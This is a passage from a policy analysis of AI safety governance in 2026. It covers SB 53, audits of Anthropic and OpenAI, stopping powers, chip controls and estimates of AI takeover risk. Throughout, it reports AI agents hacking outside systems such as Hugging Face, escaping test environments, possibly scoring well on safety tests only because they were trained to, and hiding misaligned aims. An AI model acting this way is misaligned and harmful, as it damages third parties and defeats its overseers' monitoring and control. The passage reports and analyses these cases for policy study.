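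Bonta's office has used its other powers to investigate OpenAI. It subpoenaed the company in September as part of an investigation into the hack, and *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) adds that the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state's later suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. Bonta also said that the company had failed to give detailed information about dozens of other incidents. If he is right, the state has had to go to court for information that a better reporting law would have made OpenAI hand over.

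### Whistleblowers

Employees can report what a company has missed or hidden, so whistleblower protection could make up for some of the weakness in incident reporting. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.

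The law strongly protects employees who qualify. An employee who sues has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. The law covers dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds, even one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

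But few people qualify for whistleblower protection, because a covered employee must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the broader weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

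An engineer who maintains a company's servers might notice AI agents using machines they shouldn't have access to. Her job isn't to manage catastrophic risk, so she probably isn't a covered employee under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law still applies, and would protect her if she reported a violation of the law. It may not help if the agents' behaviour is dangerous but legal, and the hack of Hugging Face showed how much alarming behaviour SB 53 leaves unregulated.

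No employee is publicly known to have used the new channels. This is weak evidence that no one has, since the internal channel is anonymous and the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports isn't due until January 2027. Even an unused channel may have some effect, because managers who know that a safety researcher can go to the attorney general have a reason to listen to her.

### Evidence for later laws

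The most developed defence of SB 53 is that governments can learn from it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that because AI changes so quickly, governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. AI companies also have much of the technical knowledge needed to write good rules.

SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by trusting companies to design their own precautions while making them disclose the evidence behind those precautions. Officials can then check what the companies claim, learn which precautions work and write better rules. Ziosi and her co-authors call the law a critical first step and accept that more should follow. They want California to build up independent testing, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems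 that can improve themselves. Two of the report's contributors have since gone to work for Anthropic and OpenAI, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

John Bailey of AEI similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

The evidence a weak law produces can reduce risk almost as much as the law does directly. In the earlier worked example, the weak law reduced the risk by 0.043 percentage points and the strong one by 1.28. Suppose evidence from the weak law would make the strong one a tenth more effective, and the strong law has a 30 percent chance of passing. The evidence then reduces the expected risk by 0.3 × 0.128, or about 0.038 percentage points. This defence of weak laws therefore holds even if the evidence is only modestly useful, provided somebody uses it.

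So far, the evidence that has visibly changed decisions came from the hacks. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, two years after he vetoed tougher ones (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In October, state lawmakers questioned AI executives at a hearing and called for broader safeguards (Leathley 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

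In November California published recommendations under which the state would set the safety standards itself, widen incident reporting, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. The announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. SB 53 had not required anyone to report the best known of these incidents.

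SB 53 may have contributed through the information it gives the state. The agency that wrote the recommendations consulted the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' summaries and incident reports. The office's staff may have learned from these documents that companies were struggling to contain their internal models, or that the reporting rule was catching few incidents. Outsiders can't check whether this happened, because the documents are confidential.

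The hack also exposed a specific flaw in the law, which left out cyberattacks that did less than $1 billion of damage. The proposal to widen incident reporting would correct this. That counts as learning, though anyone who read the bill in 2025 could have seen the gap. The hacks would probably have led to calls for tougher rules even if SB 53 had never passed. But because the law was in place, officials already had an office that receives reports and definitions they could amend.

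SB 53's spread to other states is not evidence of learning either. Ziosi and her co-authors point out that it inspired laws in New York and Illinois, but Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 six months later, before California had published any results. Both laws set a shorter reporting deadline than SB 53 and a higher penalty for later violations. These changes may well be improvements, but neither state needed to wait for California to make them.

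Learning from these laws will also be slow. Most new California laws take effect the January after they pass, Moses notes, and an earlier start usually requires a two-thirds vote. If the legislature passes the November recommendations in 2027, they will probably take effect in January 2028, about eighteen months after the hack. Illinois won't publish its first summary of incidents until 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

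California's reports in January 2027 will be the first real test of the evidence-gathering defence. If the summary of incidents is nearly empty after a year in which models escaped their test environments dozens of times, the legislature will mainly have learned that its definition of an incident was too narrow. A long list of incidents the public had never heard of would be much better evidence that the law works.

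## Voluntary commitments and outside audits

California's attorney general can sue a company that ignores the safety framework it published under SB 53. Companies face no such penalty for breaking a purely voluntary commitment, and most outside auditors can't make an AI company fix the problems they find. But companies do keep some promises and act on some criticism, so voluntary commitments and audits can still have an effect.

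### The 2023 promises to the White House

In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to look for dangers. Two researchers separately scored each company on every question, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

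The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI earned credit on 25 of the 30 questions, Anthropic on 24, Google on 23 and Apple on 4. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 scored zero.

A score of zero could mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. Only one of the eight commitments involved publishing anything, and a company has good reasons to keep its defences against theft secret. Some high scores are also misleading. Several companies got full scores for marking AI-made images and audio because they had no models that made either.

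We also can't tell from the scores how much the promises changed what companies did, which is the counterfactual share, or n, in the earlier formula. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, which doesn't attract customers. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices fitted the promises better. This suggests a low n, though some companies may have done a little more because they had promised to.

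### Promises that companies can rewrite

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a partly different group of 16 companies went further, promising to publish safety frameworks stating which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits.

The leading American developers have largely kept the first promise, as California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53. The second is much harder to judge because each company sets its own limits and can change them.

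Anthropic changed its framework in 2026. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the third version dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop, regardless of what its rivals did, if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. He also objected that Anthropic had written a weaker framework for complying with the law that had no binding provisions on models it uses internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

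Amodei's wider defence was that Anthropic had repeatedly made decisions that cost it money and improved safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and putting strict biological safeguards on its products. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported voluntarily slowing part of their models' training to improve safety after the hacking incidents of 2026. But these were decisions about particular models at particular times, and they give outsiders little idea of what either company will do when a delay would mean losing the lead. A commitment is supposed to settle that in advance, so leaving it flexible removes much of its value.

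### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary pledge on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

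The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed to do. By December 31, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

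Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. A company that missed one would risk bad publicity and annoying the White House. A company that falsely claimed to have met one could be in more trouble, because a state can sue over false assurances, as California has done with OpenAI.

The administration presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to give the public confidence that the technology works as intended. The article also reports that the White House was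 considering giving the agreement legal force.

The best argument for the accord is speed. If the companies keep to the timetable, all six will have hired auditors about three months after signing, whereas the audits Illinois law requires don't start until 2028. The accord is also more precise than the 2023 commitments, because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor. The 2023 commitments asked companies to "empower" their safety teams without saying how to tell whether they had.

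It is much harder to check whether the auditor has done anything useful. Stan notes that the accord sets no date for auditors to finish. A company could hire a firm on December 31, ask it a narrow question and truthfully say that it had met the deadline. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies report publicly, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what they had done to meet it. They also warned that a promise can give the illusion of significant action when nothing has changed. Researchers have tested in experiments whether that illusion weakens support for binding rules.

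Advocates had already objected to secrecy in a separate voluntary scheme, under which the government reviews the most capable models. In a September letter to the president, published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked him to release the framework for those reviews. If the accord's audits stay private as well, the public will learn that auditors examined the models but not what they found.

### What separates a strong audit from a weak one

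An auditor needs enough access to notice what a company's own report leaves out. Someone who reads only the report can find a bad argument in it, but will probably miss an omitted incident. Access to internal messages, test records and unreleased models makes it much harder for a company to hide or overlook a problem.

The auditor also has to be willing to give bad news. If the company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor could lose the next contract by writing a harsh report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and charge the company a fee, so that taxpayers wouldn't have to pay.

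Publishing a finding lets other people act on it. A legislator can propose a law, a customer can go elsewhere, and an employee can ask awkward questions. If the finding stays private, the company alone decides whether it matters. Even after publication, the company can usually release the model unless a regulator or a court has the power to intervene.

An invented example illustrates how much an audit could gain from the power to make a company fix every fault the auditor reports. Suppose an auditor would notice faults that account for 40 percent of the harm a company's models might do. A quarter of that harm comes from faults that are easy to fix, and the company fixes 80 percent of those. The rest comes from faults that would delay a release to fix, and the company fixes only 20 percent of those. The audit then removes 14 percent of the total harm. Doubling what the auditor notices would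 raise that to 28 percent, while adding the power to require fixes would raise it to 40 percent. If three quarters of the harm came from faults that were easy to fix, the audit would remove 26 percent without that power. So an audit without it can do a good deal against carelessness, but much less where safety conflicts with the release schedule.

The example assumes that an auditor can recognise a fault. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Without agreed rules like those an accountant uses to check a company's books, an AI auditor often has to give a personal judgement. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that other researchers can argue about it and eventually develop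 standards.

### Embedded assessors and registered auditors

Anthropic has given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to its own employees'. They have company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive information.

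In November, OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Four assessors with different specialities may notice more than one would, but if their scopes are narrow, some problems could fall outside all of them.

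Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can take away any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants must follow much stricter conflict-of-interest rules.

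METR has criticised Anthropic in public, which is some reassurance about its independence. The objection that it lacks authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish its findings, say what it had to leave out, or withdraw.

California has instead set rules for auditors. SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). It sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law, and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Neither law requires developers to be audited.

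An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to write minimum and more advanced safety standards for auditors, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. These standards would have partly met Cotra's objection, though the commission would have faced the same lack of settled methods. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) summarises a March 2026 draft that prohibited conflicts of interest and barred auditors from disclosing information without authorisation. Such a confidentiality rule protects trade secrets but could also stop an auditor from warning the public.

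If no developer chose to hire a registered auditor, the two laws would achieve almost nothing. But the accord and the Illinois law are creating demand for auditors, and California's rules could make some of the audits more independent. METR's staff can already see inside Anthropic, a leading company, but only with its permission. A system that required audits, set rules for who may carry them out and gave auditors deep access would be much stronger than any of these arrangements. The FRONTIER Act would add federal licences for evaluators.

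### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic regularly publishes a Risk Report arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about AI systems automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. Its confidence came from other sources, including its own tests. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

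Anthropic also discovered a more serious mistake while preparing for METR's scrutiny. In July, it searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while gathering material to share with METR in August, the company found transcripts it had missed, which showed a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The company might have found the fourth incident eventually, but the prospect of outside review seems to have helped it do so sooner.

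In October, METR reviewed the August Risk Report's section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer doesn't want. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR's staff had their new access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

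Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. Anthropic's safeguards and training counted for much less in that judgment. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the report's internal version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than its public evidence suggested.

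In the earlier formula, this is mostly a finding about R, the size of the risk, and it gives little reason to think that present safeguards have a high e. Models are quickly becoming more capable. If limited ability is what keeps the risk low, each new model weakens that protection, and developers will have to rely on safeguards that nobody has shown to be sufficient. METR's agreement about the July models is therefore little reassurance about their successors. It doesn't show that the safeguards will fail either, since they may work well even though they haven't yet been tested against more capable models.

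With wider access, METR could check one of Anthropic's central measurements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Much of the difference seems to have come from how Anthropic described a single number. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the speed-up had passed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less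 than two". Anthropic's public wording may have been accurate, but it hid how close the speed-up was to two, which only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative before publication, and describes what kinds of evidence were missing. Anthropic said the removals protected information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down. But much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside researchers can't work out which is right without seeing it.

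## Stopping powers, chip controls and international agreements

METR concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models is low mainly because their abilities are limited. If that's right, governments may eventually need a way to stop a more capable model, or to slow down the companies building the next one. Measures that could do this are drastic, but their expected effect is still small if officials can't tell when to use them or if no government adopts them.

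### Blocking a model

A government with the power to block a model can keep it away from people who would misuse it, or order the developer to switch it off before it does damage. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would both create this power. Officials need to know which models are dangerous to use it well, and nobody has a reliable test for that yet.

Suppose 2 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and government testers catch 60 percent of those but also wrongly flag 5 percent of the safe ones. They would block about six of the 100, five of them safe. After a few such mistakes, courts or legislators would probably demand stronger proof, which would let more dangerous models through. Better tests would help more than wider powers. If testers cut their false alarms to 1 percent, they would wrongly block roughly one model for each one they blocked correctly.

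A power over releases can also come too late to prevent harm. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who published the policy scenario *AI 2040* in July 2026, worry most about companies using AI to automate AI research at full speed, which they can do without releasing anything. In August the forecasters proposed some domestic limits, which Hamamoto summarises in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026). One would make companies devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70 percent, to serving outside customers. Another would let companies automate research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

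An inspector could enforce these limits without deciding whether any particular model was dangerous. But companies would have a strong motive to pass research off as customer service, and the limits would slow harmless research too.

Officials could also abuse a stopping power. A president could threaten to block the models of a company that had criticised him. Court review reduces that risk, but a dangerous model could do more harm while the court decides.

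### Export controls on chips

Export controls limit how much computing power a rival country can buy. The United States first restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2026 it loosened the rules so that officials could approve sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case. The H200 is a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in December 2025 that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get more than 20 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. By its estimate, unrestricted H200 sales to China could shrink that advantage to less than 7 times, and in the extreme case to near parity. Licensed sales should have a smaller effect.

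Smuggling weakens the controls by an uncertain amount. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. This wide range makes it hard to judge how well the controls work, and the figures are now two years old.

Even perfectly enforced chip controls would reduce the risk of catastrophe only indirectly. They slow Chinese developers but don't restrain American ones, whose models broke into outside organisations in 2026. A larger American lead could give American companies time for safety work, but they would have to choose to use it that way. In one branch of *AI 2040*, the companies tell the president they can put 20 percent of their computing power into safety and still comfortably outpace China, and the race continues.

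The controls could also make a later agreement with China harder by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry outside anyone else's supervision. The AI Futures Project recommends enforcing the existing controls. But Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, lists "enforcing or repealing export controls" among the useful things policy staff could work on, so he may see a case for either.

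Slowing American AI companies might also slow Chinese ones, which would have less to copy. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, and can learn from leaked research methods.

### Protecting models from theft

Blocking a model's release achieves little if someone has already stolen its weights. The thief can remove the safeguards and run the model where no regulator can reach it, though running it still takes chips. Export controls and security requirements therefore support each other. Defences that stop a thief from copying the weights may also stop a model from copying itself to outside computers.

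A security requirement could make companies limit which employees can access model weights, monitor data leaving their networks, and have outsiders try to break in. SB 53 only requires large developers to describe and follow protections they choose themselves.

How much a legal security requirement would add depends on who is trying to steal the models. A company already has a commercial reason to protect its models from competitors and ordinary criminals. It has much less reason to pay for defences against a foreign intelligence service, especially if they slow its own researchers down. If a rule targeted theft by governments rather than criminals, a larger share of its benefit would therefore be protection that companies wouldn't have provided anyway, but the rule would also be more expensive and more likely to fail.

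Securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation or stop an employee from remembering how a training method works. If companies protected every research idea as strictly as the weights, outsiders would find it harder to notice unsafe practices. *AI 2040* therefore recommends publishing almost all AI research, partly so that rival companies and auditors can raise the alarm if someone trains a hidden loyalty into a model.

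Very good security could be destabilising. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) discusses a world in which countries hold back because each threatens to sabotage the others' most dangerous projects. Security there would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for governments to see what their rivals were doing. A government that could not observe a rival's project might see that as a reason to attack.

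### The case for an agreed halt

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for stopping the development of the most advanced AI. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the institute's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

MIRI's argument starts from the companies' stated goal of building such systems, which many experts think they will reach within a few years. Developers have little understanding of how these systems work and no robust way to control them. MIRI therefore regards loss of control, probably ending in human extinction, as the default outcome. Fixing faults as they appear may not be enough, because some may stay hidden. Kokotajlo, who shares much of this worry, told Rodriguez and Cox that a very capable system with the wrong aims might conceal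 them until it no longer needed to.

Barnett and Scher want governments to begin by building an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and technical tools they would need to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. They expect it to lead to a halt until researchers can justify confidence that it's safe to continue, which could take decades. They argue that even people who don't want a halt now should want humanity to be able to stop if it decides to.

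They compare a halt with three other paths: light regulation like today's, an American government project to get far ahead of everyone else, and a stand-off based on threats of sabotage. They rate the risk of losing control as high on the first two paths, medium in a stand-off and low under a halt. They concede that a halt would be hard to carry out and would delay the benefits of AI. It also isn't a complete strategy, they say, because someone would still have to work out how to make advanced AI safe.

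Verification would depend mainly on chips, which are much easier to track than software. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from a handful of factories, and a single Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China first make owners declare their data centres, then send inspectors to each other's sites and install devices to check that nobody is training new models. By the end of the first year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its AI computing power. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

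### Could a halt hold?

A hidden project with 1 percent of the world's chips would be far behind at first. But how much those chips can do depends on training methods, which companies keep improving. If better methods made each chip 100 times as effective, the hidden 1 percent could do as much as the world's entire stock does now. A lasting halt therefore also has to slow the discovery of new methods, which inspectors can't count as they can chips.

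Ordinary computers are another possible loophole. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that if production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, the AI Futures Project would consider capping it or redesigning the chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

Agreements also collapse. Scott Alexander, who contributed to *AI 2040* and wrote *Introducing Plan A* (2026), cites arms control as the precedent: Russia and the United States let their last big nuclear treaty expire in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project thinks even a well-run halt would plausibly fail within about a decade. It prefers a slowdown it calls Plan A, in which governments put off superintelligence until 2040 but let companies build better AI gradually, so that safety researchers have more capable systems to study.

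But Plan A could make a collapse of the deal worse. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the world would keep building chips during the slowdown, so total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then failed, companies could race far faster than they can today. Under the plan, China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its own in Mongolia, so that each could have the other's computers destroyed if the other broke the agreement. That might deter cheating, but it requires both governments to place their most valuable machines where a rival can destroy them.

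Critics also fear that a body able to stop any large training run would have too much power. It could protect established companies from new ones, or extend its inspections to ordinary computer users. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of locking in a bad political order as medium even under a halt. A race carries a similar danger, because the winner might control many obedient superintelligent systems. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked on it, so there would be no single world regulator.

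A halt would delay benefits such as medical treatments, which would arrive too late for some people who need them. Kokotajlo thinks the lost benefits are easy to exaggerate, because he expects even today's AI, without further improvement, to change society over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz says the loudest objection is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so nobody should sacrifice much to delay it. This is a good argument against stopping all advanced training, but a weaker one against banning only superintelligence, because such a ban would sacrifice little as long as nobody was close to building it.

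### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, has tried to estimate how much these efforts would reduce the risk of AI systems taking control from humans. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he described several levels of political will and estimated how much time each would allow for safety work. A strong international agreement might give ten years, the American government acting alone one to three years, and a leading company using up its lead two to nine months. He considered the present situation to be roughly one in which a small team inside each company would do what it could with limited computing power.

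He then estimated the takeover risk at each level. He put it at about 45 percent with roughly present effort and 7 percent under the strong agreement. These figures are one informed person's opinion, since no data exist to calculate them from.

In 2026 Greenblatt raised the second figure to about 19 percent. He had come to think that a strong agreement would reduce the risk significantly less than he first estimated, and that a lot would depend on how well governments carried it out and how focused their political will was. He also changed his definitions to match those in *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote, so the old and new figures aren't strictly comparable. The estimated benefit fell by almost a third, from 38 percentage points to 26.

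His estimates also combine the effect of a treaty with the effect of governments taking the risk seriously. A government willing to accept foreign inspectors would probably also fund safety research and enforce its own laws. Two reluctant governments that signed the same treaty and then neglected it would be unlikely to achieve a 26-point reduction.

*AI 2040* uses similar letters for its plans. The table gives the takeover risks implied by the estimates of Eli Lifland, another *AI 2040* author, and the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each plan. Hamamoto reports both sets of figures. Lifland says he is very unsure of the precise numbers but confident that Plan A is much better than the others listed.

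| Plan | What happens | Takeover risk | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a verified slowdown and make research public | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's projects and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation and measures such as export controls buy time | 55% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company gives up part of its lead for safety | 60% | 10–20% |
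| D | Companies race, with at least 1 percent of resources spent on safety | 75% | 25–50% |

Greenblatt is the most optimistic of the five about Plan D, giving it the same 45 percent risk as before. Kokotajlo, the most pessimistic, puts the risk at 90 percent. People who expect disaster by default will see more value in a treaty, even if they agree with Greenblatt about how well one would work.

### When the odds are low

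On Greenblatt's revised figures, moving from present effort to a strong agreement would cut the risk by 26 percentage points. If the agreement has a 5 percent chance of happening, the expected cut is only 1.3 points. The value of campaigning for it also depends on how much a campaign could change that chance.

By Lifland's numbers, Plan A, which needs a treaty with China, cuts the risk by 47 percentage points compared with Plan D, while Plan C+, which relies on domestic regulation, cuts it by 20. Suppose a year's campaigning could raise the chance of Plan C+ by 2 percentage points. The same effort spent on Plan A would do more good only if it raised that plan's chance by more than about 0.85 points. Nobody knows whether it could, because negotiating with China is much harder than passing an American law, but a treaty can be worth working on even if it is much less achievable than the law.

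The two campaigns may also help each other. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he regretted writing a scenario in which almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks strong domestic rules would make a deal more likely.

The odds can also change quickly. In late July 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI research. Kokotajlo said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it, which he found very encouraging. He had already changed his estimate of Plan A's chances, less than a month after publishing it. A single incident or a new president could move the odds much further, since an agreement could begin with only two governments.

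Preparing for such a moment is hard once it has arrived. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a crisis makes both governments willing to negotiate. They would then reach a working agreement 5 percent of the time if they started from nothing, but 15 percent of the time if chips were already tracked and inspectors trained. The preparation would add 2 percentage points to the overall chance of an agreement and, on Greenblatt's figures, cut the expected risk by about half a percentage point. The Off Switch is largely preparation of this kind, and it may be worthwhile even for someone who thinks a halt is unlikely.

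### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that people on both sides of this debate rely too much on controlling AI itself. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. They accept that slowing AI can provide valuable time, but they consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence.

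Resilience covers measures such as repairing vulnerable software, keeping hospitals running when their computers fail, and checking orders for synthetic DNA. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they are learning to guard against its risks. Testing by developers can't replace resilience measures. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for detecting sepsis that seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases once hospitals used it.

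These defences work against stolen and foreign models as well as American companies' products, so they cover more cases than a blocking power. A country can also build them without China's consent, which makes them much more likely to be put in place than a treaty.

Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up, because some technologies, including biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against. Resilience would also do little against a superintelligent system that could find a way around every precaution. Kapoor and colleagues value these defences much more than MIRI does, because they expect slow-moving institutions to limit what such a system could do, whereas MIRI expects the system to overwhelm those institutions.

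DNA screening, one of the two safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic forecasts, has better evidence behind it than most of these measures. In mid-2026, American law still didn't require it.

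## Experiments on whether small measures weaken support for larger ones

People who might have demanded a strong measure may lose interest once a weak one is available. Researchers can test this by asking some people about a strong measure alone and others about the same one alongside a weak measure. Most experiments so far deal with climate policy, where the strong measure is usually a tax or a regulation and the weak one is a small change that costs people almost nothing.

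### A carbon tax and an easier alternative

A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. Economists had argued for a decade about whether nudges draw support away from taxes and rules. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein write in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that they found no research supporting either side. They ran six experiments in 2017 and 2018.

In one of the experiments, 201 Americans read about a tax of $40 on each ton of carbon emissions and a green-energy default, under which electricity companies would put customers on a renewable plan unless they opted out. Participants then imagined that they were policymakers. Half could pass the tax or do nothing, and 70 percent of them passed it. The other half could pass the tax, the default, both or neither, and only 55 percent of them passed the tax.

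In some of the other experiments, participants gave their views on one policy before the other was mentioned. Some experiments replaced the carbon tax with higher social security contributions and the green-energy default with automatic enrolment in a pension plan. The table shows how much support the tax or the higher contributions received in each comparison.

| Comparison | Participants | Support without the default, or before hearing of it | Support with the default, or after hearing of it | Clearly more than chance? |
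|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| Repeat of the first experiment | 401 | 72% | 63% | No |
| Repeat that stressed the tax's cost to consumers | 399 | 46% | 38% | No |
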